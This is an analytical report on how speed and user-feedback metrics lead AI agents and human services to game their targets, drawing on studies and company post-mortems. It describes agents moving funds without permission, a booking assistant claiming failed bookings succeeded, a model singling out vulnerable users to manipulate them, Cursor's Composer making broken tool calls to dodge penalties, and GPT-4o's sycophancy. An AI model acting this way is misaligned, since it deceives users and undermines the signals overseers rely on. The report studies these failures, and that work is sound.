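Another study from the same company suggests that hidden scores can reduce reward hacking. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the code that controls how a second agent searches for solutions and what it remembers. The underlying language model stayed the same. After each rewrite, the new version worked on a set of research tasks and saw its visible scores. The system kept the rewrite only if the new version also beat the previous best on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

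The researchers then gave several versions a set of kernel tasks that had not been used in the selection. They again compared each kernel's speed when run alone with its effect inside a training program. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast when run alone and either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed there. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The last column converts their percentages into counts.

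| Agent | Hacking rate | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 21 |
| Version from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent designed by people | 39% | 15 |

The final version beat the human-designed agent by only three combinations, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing, although the combinations aren't fully independent, because the same kernel can appear in more than one. These rates aren't comparable with the 73.8 percent in the earlier study, which used a different definition of a hack and gave its agents 100 rounds instead of 20.

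Reward hacking fell even though nobody had asked for that. A plausible reason is that rewrites were selected on hidden scores, so one that only helped the agent fool the visible score would have had no advantage. One change in the final version also adds a reminder to every request for code that hidden data will determine the model's score. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites made the difference, and they had no comparison run that selected on visible scores.

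A company could still copy the basic idea cheaply. If its support agent has a response-time target, the team could have people grade a sample of each version's replies and use the grades to choose between versions, without ever feeding them back to the agent. The grades would eventually become a target too, because the team would be selecting for them, but they cover much more of what customers want than speed does.

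### Agents that learn from simulated users

All the agents so far were scored by tests. A support agent's score may come from customers instead, and their reactions can change how it behaves. Researchers have studied this with simulated users and software, so they can watch harmful behaviour develop without exposing real customers to it.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) studied models that adapt to feedback without further training. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to get more engagement, with its earlier posts in its context. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, agents carried out tasks in simulated software that sometimes returned errors. An agent that couldn't pay a bill because the account was short of money might move funds from another account without permission.

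Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. A support agent that receives its average response time after every reply could go wrong in the same way. It might make its replies shorter and shorter because the shortest ones improved the average. A test with unconnected questions would miss this, because the behaviour develops over many replies.

Williams and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings. One model, a booking assistant, learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. A user who rates the chat as it ends doesn't yet know the booking failed, so the lie earns a better score than the truth.

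In another experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while treating everyone else properly. A company that read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect only two to involve vulnerable users, and could easily conclude that its agent was fine.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer service agent that keeps a memory of past cases and their ratings. Refunds had earned high ratings, so the agent started offering them to customers who hadn't asked. This is almost the opposite of the curt agent's behaviour, because customers get more than they wanted and the company pays for it. Replacing the speed score with a satisfaction score could therefore swap one kind of reward hacking for another.

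These experiments give good evidence that agents can learn to exploit feedback, and reward hacking has since appeared in a live product, Cursor's coding assistant. But the simulated users are language models following the researchers' instructions. They don't pay for a subscription, compare the service with a competitor's or discover at the airport that they have no booking. Real customers would find out about many of the failures later, and their complaints might make the lie earn the agent less reward than it did in the simulation. They might also leave without complaining, and then the agent would get no signal. Simulation can't show which is more common, because the researchers decide when simulated users leave.

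## Deployed models trained on user reactions

Some companies use users' reactions, such as ratings or whether people keep a model's edit, to train their models or to choose between versions. A reaction usually reflects usefulness better than response time does, because a customer who gets a useless answer may rate it poorly. But reactions are proxy metrics too, and models have learned to exploit them.

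Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves, which decide what failures to describe and often leave out the numbers. None of them trained a model on speed alone. Their reports show what happens when a company optimises a live product for an imperfect signal, but not whether rewarding speed shortens answers.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Developers of early chatbots often treated long conversations as a sign of quality. In 2023, for example, Irvine and colleagues optimised chatbots for engagement, which they measured partly by how often users asked for a different reply.

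In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) compared several such signals using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online. For each signal, they trained a model to predict the user's reaction, such as whether the user would reply at all or reply joyfully. They then used best-of-20 sampling, scoring each candidate reply by the predicted reaction.

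Picking messages that were likely to get any reply made the chatbot more provocative. The share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 percent, and that of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into replying once more. Human judges liked these messages no better than the originals. Picking messages for joyful replies cut the controversial share to 8.5 percent, and the judges preferred the results.

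The researchers worked from stored conversations and didn't try the new versions on live users. The percentages also suggest samples of only about 200 messages, so the rise in unfriendly messages could be chance.

### Acceptance rates and short suggestions

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, is the closest deployed example of a system optimised for a metric that favours short output. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for its acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

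In an invented example, one version offers 100 suggestions of 5 characters each, and programmers accept 60. Another offers 100 suggestions of 40 characters each, and programmers accept 30. The first has twice the acceptance rate but contributes only 300 characters of code, compared with 1,200 from the second. GitHub therefore started optimising for other measures too, including how many accepted characters programmers keep.

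GitHub had the opposite problem while developing a newer model. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long suggestions full of comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. With the finished model, latency fell by 35 percent, yet programmers accepted 12 percent more of the suggestions and kept 20 percent more characters. GitHub doesn't say how short the original suggestions were, so its account is only weak evidence that the acceptance rate made them shorter.

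Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also wanted a high acceptance rate for its autocomplete feature, Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the approach with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and zero if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

average reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

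The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. If the reward were for the acceptance rate alone, the model could score highest by making only suggestions that were almost certain to be accepted.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The new model had mostly stopped making suggestions that users didn't want, so the reduction was a real improvement.

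### Cursor's coding agent

An agent can also exploit a reward of zero for doing nothing, as Cursor found with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands for the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains Composer on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

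Composer relies on tool calls, which are requests such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Suppose the agent gets 1 point for success and −1 for failure, and it succeeds at one in five hard tasks. Attempting a hard task earns it −0.6 points on average, while a broken tool call earns 0. Training therefore makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and broken calls can replace them because they aren't penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures.

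Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, especially if the request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

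A support agent with a response-time target could use the same trick. Asking "Could you tell me more about the problem?" takes far fewer tokens than explaining how to return a parcel, and it looks like good service.

Cursor also reports A/B test results for improvements to Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Composer therefore doesn't seem to have become faster by doing worse work.

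Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these results, and it doesn't explain where the time savings came from. The two quality measures may also overlap with the reactions that Cursor used as rewards, in which case they wouldn't be an independent check.

When Cursor trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, it does charge for length, but only as one part of a reward that also covers the quality of the code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

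length penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of x add 2 points to the penalty, but going from 99 units to 102 adds only 0.3. This strongly encourages the agent to finish easy tasks quickly, but gives it much less reason to cut a long task short. A fixed penalty per token would add the same amount in both cases. Cursor found that the agent learned from penalties like this to make several tool calls at once, which saves time without skipping any work.

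### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a reply, and they do this for about one reply in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts.

Meta first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. The company then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Their rewards all weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta compared the versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

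| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation they've enjoyed, so replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average reply. The model learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. This is another case of causal Goodhart, because goodbyes often come at the end of good conversations but don't make them good.

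The goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline, and about 20,800 more of its replies contained "bye". If those replies received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 21 of the extra hearts.

Most of the rest may have come from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. It is hard to tell whether that was reward hacking, because the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users may really want a warmer chatbot.

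The increase for the aggressive version is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's increase is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 19 percent. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts increased. Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's drop as 16 percent, but percentages mean little for a reward model's score because only differences between scores matter. The difference of 0.25 means that people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, by the usual formula for turning scores into choices. The loss per answer is modest, but it would affect far more users than the few who give hearts. The rate of safety violations also rose, from 11.4 percent for the baseline to 12.8 percent for the moderate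 version and 12.7 percent for the aggressive one.

Average reply length changed by no more than 2 percent, so a company that monitored only length would have missed all of this. Han and colleagues found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading replies. They also found that both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A support agent could keep its answers at full length but stop asking whether the customer's problem was solved.

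To address this, Han and colleagues tried several weights and compared the results. The moderate version gained some hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness, and it didn't repeat goodbyes the way the aggressive version did. But "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as in the baseline. They suggest that future training could reward hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which should mean that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation earns no reward.

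Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to stay. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the average rate is only 0.1 percent, and the aggressive version raised it by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused people to stay, an increase that small would raise the odds by only about 0.02 percent.

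### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

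Adding a new signal can favour flattery over honesty even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the main signal and 0.3 on ratings, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. If the weight on ratings rises to 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.10.

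OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published the weights. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

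The company had run A/B tests before the launch, but these measured much the same thing as the new reward: users' ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A flattering model will do well on all three if people like flattery.

The tests were a second way that user reactions could shape the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested a handful of versions on users, and that users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

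Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other evaluations looked good. The company chose to trust favourable data from users over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

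OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

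The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, but only if the company measures satisfaction well, because HH would have looked like an improvement if judged by daily return visits.

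Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts doubted targeted fixes would be enough and thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, but three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

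A company can also lose users' goodwill by removing sycophancy. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-4o still had devoted users in 2026. In *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, Schechner (2026) describes one who started crying when he learned that OpenAI planned to retire the model.

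Here, worse answers made users more likely to return, at least during the A/B test, which is a counterexample to the last step in the speed story, where worse answers drive users away. But flattery is pleasant to read, so users may react very differently to a curt reply that leaves out the refund instructions.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition.

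Cursor reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, showed unexpected reward hacking on synthetic tasks in which it had to restore deleted features and was rewarded for passing tests. These tasks had no user to object to the result, whereas in live use a programmer can often see straight away that the code doesn't run, and can undo the edit or complain.

But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and Composer's reward didn't. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls and needless questions, but Cursor's system didn't lower the reward when they occurred. The company caught the falling edit rate through its own monitoring. Most user feedback also arrives within an hour of an edit, so a bug that appears weeks later probably won't lower the agent's reward.

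The argument is weaker still if users like the bad behaviour. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments published in *Science* with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28 percent less willing to apologise or try to resolve a conflict, yet they preferred such models. A reward based on their reactions would have encouraged the behaviour. ChatGPT users did expose the problem within days, but through public complaints after the release. The ratings and return visits in the A/B test had favoured the update.

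Users also adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score without answering any question better, by leading users to ask questions it already handles well. Suppose customers learn that a support agent is useless with complicated returns and start phoning about those instead. The agent's remaining chats are easier, so its average rating goes up.

The same adaptation can hide a real improvement. If the company then releases a version that handles returns well, an A/B test may show little benefit at first, because customers have stopped asking the agent about returns. Their reactions can't reflect the improvement until they discover it.

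If a company rewards an agent only for response speed, its users can't provide the check that Jackson and colleagues describe. The agent's score is the same whether a short reply solves the customer's problem or makes the customer furious. Adding customer ratings to the reward would help, and curt answers should be easier to catch than flattery, because few customers like incomplete answers. But if customers rated each chat as it ended, the ratings could miss failures that appear later, as happened with the simulated booking assistant.

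## Services run to a speed target

In the cases below, people chose speed or brevity by turning down a setting, telling a model to be brief or giving human workers a time limit. The cases are therefore evidence of what is lost by going faster, but not of what an agent learns when it is rewarded for speed. Only some involve gaming, and the clearest example is the English ambulance service, where staff could alter the times they reported.

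### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Two were deliberate trade-offs, and one contained a bug.

| Change | Type | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
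|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Deliberate trade-off | March 4 | April 7 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | Bug | March 26 | April 10 |
| Word limits on the agent's text | Deliberate trade-off | April 16 | April 20 |

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. Anthropic initially set the default to high for Opus 4.6, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so the company lowered the default to medium. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It also helped users stay within their usage limits.

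Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices to remind them that they could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company restored the old default, because users said they would rather have the more intelligent version and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Anthropic's tests detected this loss of quality before the launch. Either they underestimated it, or users minded a small loss more than the company expected. The average loss can also be small even when the loss on difficult tasks is large, as in the experiments with length penalties. But the complaints don't show what most users wanted, since people who were happy with the faster version had little reason to complain.

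Anthropic introduced the word limits with the launch of Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write a lot. The company says writing more makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality.

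While investigating the complaints, Anthropic measured the effect of individual lines in the instructions by removing them and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits four days after introducing them.

This is good evidence that asking for brevity can make a 2026 model worse, which Giskard's results for older models couldn't show. The size of the effect is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and it reports a drop on only one of the evaluations it ran. It also says the limits made the model worse in combination with other changes to the instructions.

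As worded, the exception for tasks that need more detail seems to cover only the final response. An agent can use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it plans to do next, so a strict limit there might remove useful notes. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two limits caused the harm.

### The bug

The third change was meant to help people returning to a session after a break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. It also keeps a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. If the user is away for more than an hour, that copy expires and the system has to process the conversation again. Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once at that point, so there would be less to process.

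Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. The model kept working but gradually lost track of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing its processed copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their limits faster than expected.

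Nobody at Anthropic chose to accept this loss, so the bug isn't evidence of how much quality a company has to give up for speed. Speed may not have been the main motive. In its account, Anthropic mentions both a shorter wait and a lower cost to users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and that latency was "a convenient excuse".

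Cost may also explain the other changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Less reasoning and shorter text save users time and save the company computing power, so an outsider can't easily tell which the company was after.

### Why the first evaluations missed the damage

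Anthropic started looking into the complaints in early March but couldn't at first tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, happened to hide the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus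 4.6 didn't.

The first evaluations of the word limits were too narrow. Small drops in performance are also hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of coding tasks and a new instruction lowers that to 67 percent. If each attempt is independent, a team would need about 3,800 attempts with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a test of a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

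Users had some evidence that Anthropic's evaluations did not provide. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit can't establish how much each of Anthropic's changes contributed, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of the audit's claims.

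Anthropic says users made it possible to find the problems by sending in feedback or posting examples it could reproduce. Such reports depend on someone watching the agent work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they use the agent interactively, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Anthropic has since changed how it releases such updates:

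- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and staff will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

The last of these makes intelligence a guardrail metric for changes that save time or tokens. It should catch another set of word limits sooner, but it might not have prevented the cut in reasoning effort, because Anthropic already knew from its tests that quality would fall a little and judged the loss acceptable.

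### Klarna's fast assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, reported good results from its AI customer service assistant, although it has become a standard example of AI customer service gone wrong. Klarna (2024) announced that in its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customers were resolving their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Satisfaction was level with that for human workers, and repeat inquiries had dropped by 25 percent.

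Klarna reported a 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries, which it attributed to more accurate handling of customers' problems. Some blogs reverse this and say that repeat contacts rose by 25 percent, which would make Klarna an excellent example of fast answers that don't solve the problem. But its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, also gave the figure as a reduction in an interview with CBS News, and OpenAI's customer story *Klarna* has the same number. These figures all come from Klarna and haven't been independently confirmed by either source, and the company's announcement doesn't explain how it counts a repeat inquiry.

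Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, explains that customers used to wait while a human worker dealt with several chats at once. An assistant that can talk to everyone at the same time removes that wait even if its replies are as long as a person's, so the improvement from 11 minutes to 2 doesn't mean that its answers are short.

The comparison may also overstate the assistant's advantage, because in 2025 the 11-minute figure was for chats with human workers, who handle more of the complex problems. If the 2-minute figure covers only the assistant's chats, the average customer waits longer than that. With two thirds of chats taking 2 minutes and one third taking 11, the average would be 5 minutes, which is still less than half the old time.

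The programmer and writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he said it recited the company's documentation and quickly passed him on to a person, though he praised it for not making things up. A quick handover can be good service, but it can also make an assistant's times look better than they are if the company counts the handover as the end of the chat.

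In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He didn't blame speed, and because Klarna had been outsourcing its human support as well as automating it, he wasn't necessarily blaming the assistant either.

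The retreat was also smaller than many headlines suggested. The new scheme began with two workers, and a Klarna spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "still AI-first". A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the assistant was taking on more work, including harder questions it couldn't answer at launch.

Klarna gave Kantrowitz some updated figures, but those for repeat inquiries, resolution times and share of chats were the same as in the 2024 announcement. The results may not have changed in over a year, or the company may have repeated the old figures. The description of a figure can also change. CX Dive (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "response times" had improved by 82 percent, which matches the drop in resolution time from 11 minutes to 2. A reader could easily take this to mean that the assistant writes its replies faster.

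Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the launch. Both accounts could be true if most customers ask simple questions. Suppose 90 out of 100 customers have simple questions, and the assistant raises the number of them who are satisfied from 72 to 77. If the number satisfied among the other 10 falls from 8 to 3, overall satisfaction stays at 80 percent, even though most customers with complicated questions are now dissatisfied.

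Klarna is weak evidence that optimising for speed lowers quality. Its answers became much faster and its chief executive admitted to lower quality, but he blamed a different metric, and nobody has published data showing whether the faster answers were worse.

### When silence counts as help

Klarna's figures depend on knowing when the company has solved a customer's problem. Companies often can't learn this from customers, because many leave a chat without saying whether it helped. Some support software counts those chats as successes.

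The software company Intercom charges its clients for two kinds of resolution by its support agent, Fin. Intercom's *Fin pricing* defines a "confirmed resolution" as one where the customer said the last answer was satisfactory, and a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough. An "assumed resolution" is one where the customer left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

Assuming that a customer who leaves silently was helped is sometimes right, because someone who has just found out how to reset a password has no reason to stay and say so. But customers who give up, phone the company or move to a competitor also leave silently. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 30 confirm that Fin helped, 50 leave silently and 20 ask for a person. The resolution rate counts the first two groups, so it is 80 percent. If half of the silent customers had given up, Fin helped only 55.

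One of Intercom's clients wrote in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a post on the company's forum, that many conversations assumed to be resolved weren't. The client saw a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions, usually on more complex or personal questions. This is one client's impression, without figures.

As a safeguard, Intercom doesn't count a conversation as resolved if the customer asks for a person or sends a follow-up request. According to a user in the thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, the customer must also stay silent for 24 hours, and Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer reopens the chat later. But these rules depend on what the customer does, not on what the client's staff find. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom corrected its earlier statement that a later reply from the client's staff would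 cancel the charge. If an employee notices that Fin gave a wrong answer and steps in before the customer complains, the conversation can still count as resolved.

A customer who comes back by phone or email may be harder to link to the original chat. In August 2026 a forum user asked about this in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. One experienced user doubted that stricter counting was worth much in his business, where over half the cases came from user errors or people not reading the documentation. He cared more about keeping those cases away from his staff. An assumed resolution may be close enough to what a company like his wants.

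Zendesk, which sells competing software, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI model check that the bot's answer was relevant. For bots that handle support tickets, Zendesk says that a language model reads the conversation to confirm that the customer's request "was actually satisfactorily resolved". This should catch replies that are obviously off the point. It can't catch a confident, relevant answer that turns out to be false, such as the promise of a refund that never arrives, because the model checks only the conversation.

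Time to resolution is normally a safer speed metric because it is hard to lower with curt answers. But if silence counts as a resolution, customers who give up instead of asking again are counted as resolved. A support agent with this target could improve its score by giving discouraging answers that end the conversation. There seems to be no public evidence that Fin or Zendesk's bots have learned to do this, but a company that trains or selects agents on assumed resolutions would reward it.

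### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

People worked under speed targets long before AI agents did, and England's ambulance services are among the best-studied examples. From 1996 their target was to reach 75 percent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2002–03 the government made this target a key part of its star ratings, which publicly graded each health service organisation.

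Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that performance then jumped. By the end of that year, even the worst ambulance service was reaching nearly 70 percent of category A calls in time. The target hadn't changed, so the threat of a bad public rating is the most likely reason.

A comparison within the United Kingdom supports this. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland didn't include the target in a star rating. In *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (2009), Bevan and Richard Hamblin found that only England met the target. The other countries missed it by so much that their services would have failed under England's ratings. The countries also differ in geography and funding, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

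Some of England's improvement existed only in the records. Bevan and Hood describe evidence that about a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Normally the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. In these services it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which suggests staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time.

Small changes to recorded response times can matter a lot near a threshold. Suppose a service aims to reach 75 percent of patients within eight minutes. Out of 1,000 patients, it reaches 700 in that time and another 60 within nine minutes. If staff record 50 of those 60 as on time, the service goes from 70 to 75 percent and meets its target, though no ambulance has arrived any sooner. Changing the records this way can't make up for a large shortfall, because only a limited number of calls are just over the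 limit.

Services also started the clock at different points and differed in which calls they put in category A. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Bevan and Hood report that some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases in category A. This could delay help for those patients, which is worse than a false record.

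The target therefore produced both faster ambulances and misleading figures. It's hard to say how much of the measured gain was real, because the same records are the evidence for both. A speed target is also much less risky here than for the curt support agent, because a fast arrival is a large part of good care for a patient whose heart has stopped, while a fast reply is only a small part of good customer service.

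Services also got no credit under the eight-minute limit for shortening a very slow response if it still missed the limit. Cutting a wait from 25 minutes to 12 did not improve the score, but cutting one from 8.5 minutes to 7.5 did. A support agent with a ten-second target would have the same incentive to shorten its 11-second replies and ignore the customers waiting 40 seconds. It would also gain nothing by cutting an 8-second reply to 2 seconds.

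### Call centres and handle time

Call centres are closer to the running example, because their workers can save time by giving less help. Handle time, the time a worker spends on each case, is easy to record. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that workers under pressure to lower handle time will put less effort into whatever the company doesn't measure.

In an extreme case, workers can shorten calls by hanging up on customers. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), Lawrence Brown, Noah Gans and colleagues studied a year of calls to a bank in Israel. They found unusually many calls lasting only a few seconds and traced them to workers who hung up on customers to get a short rest. They say such behaviour often results from incentive schemes that put too much weight on short calls. The workers at this bank wanted a break, so the case shows how easily someone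 can fake a short call, but not that a handle-time target caused the hang-ups.

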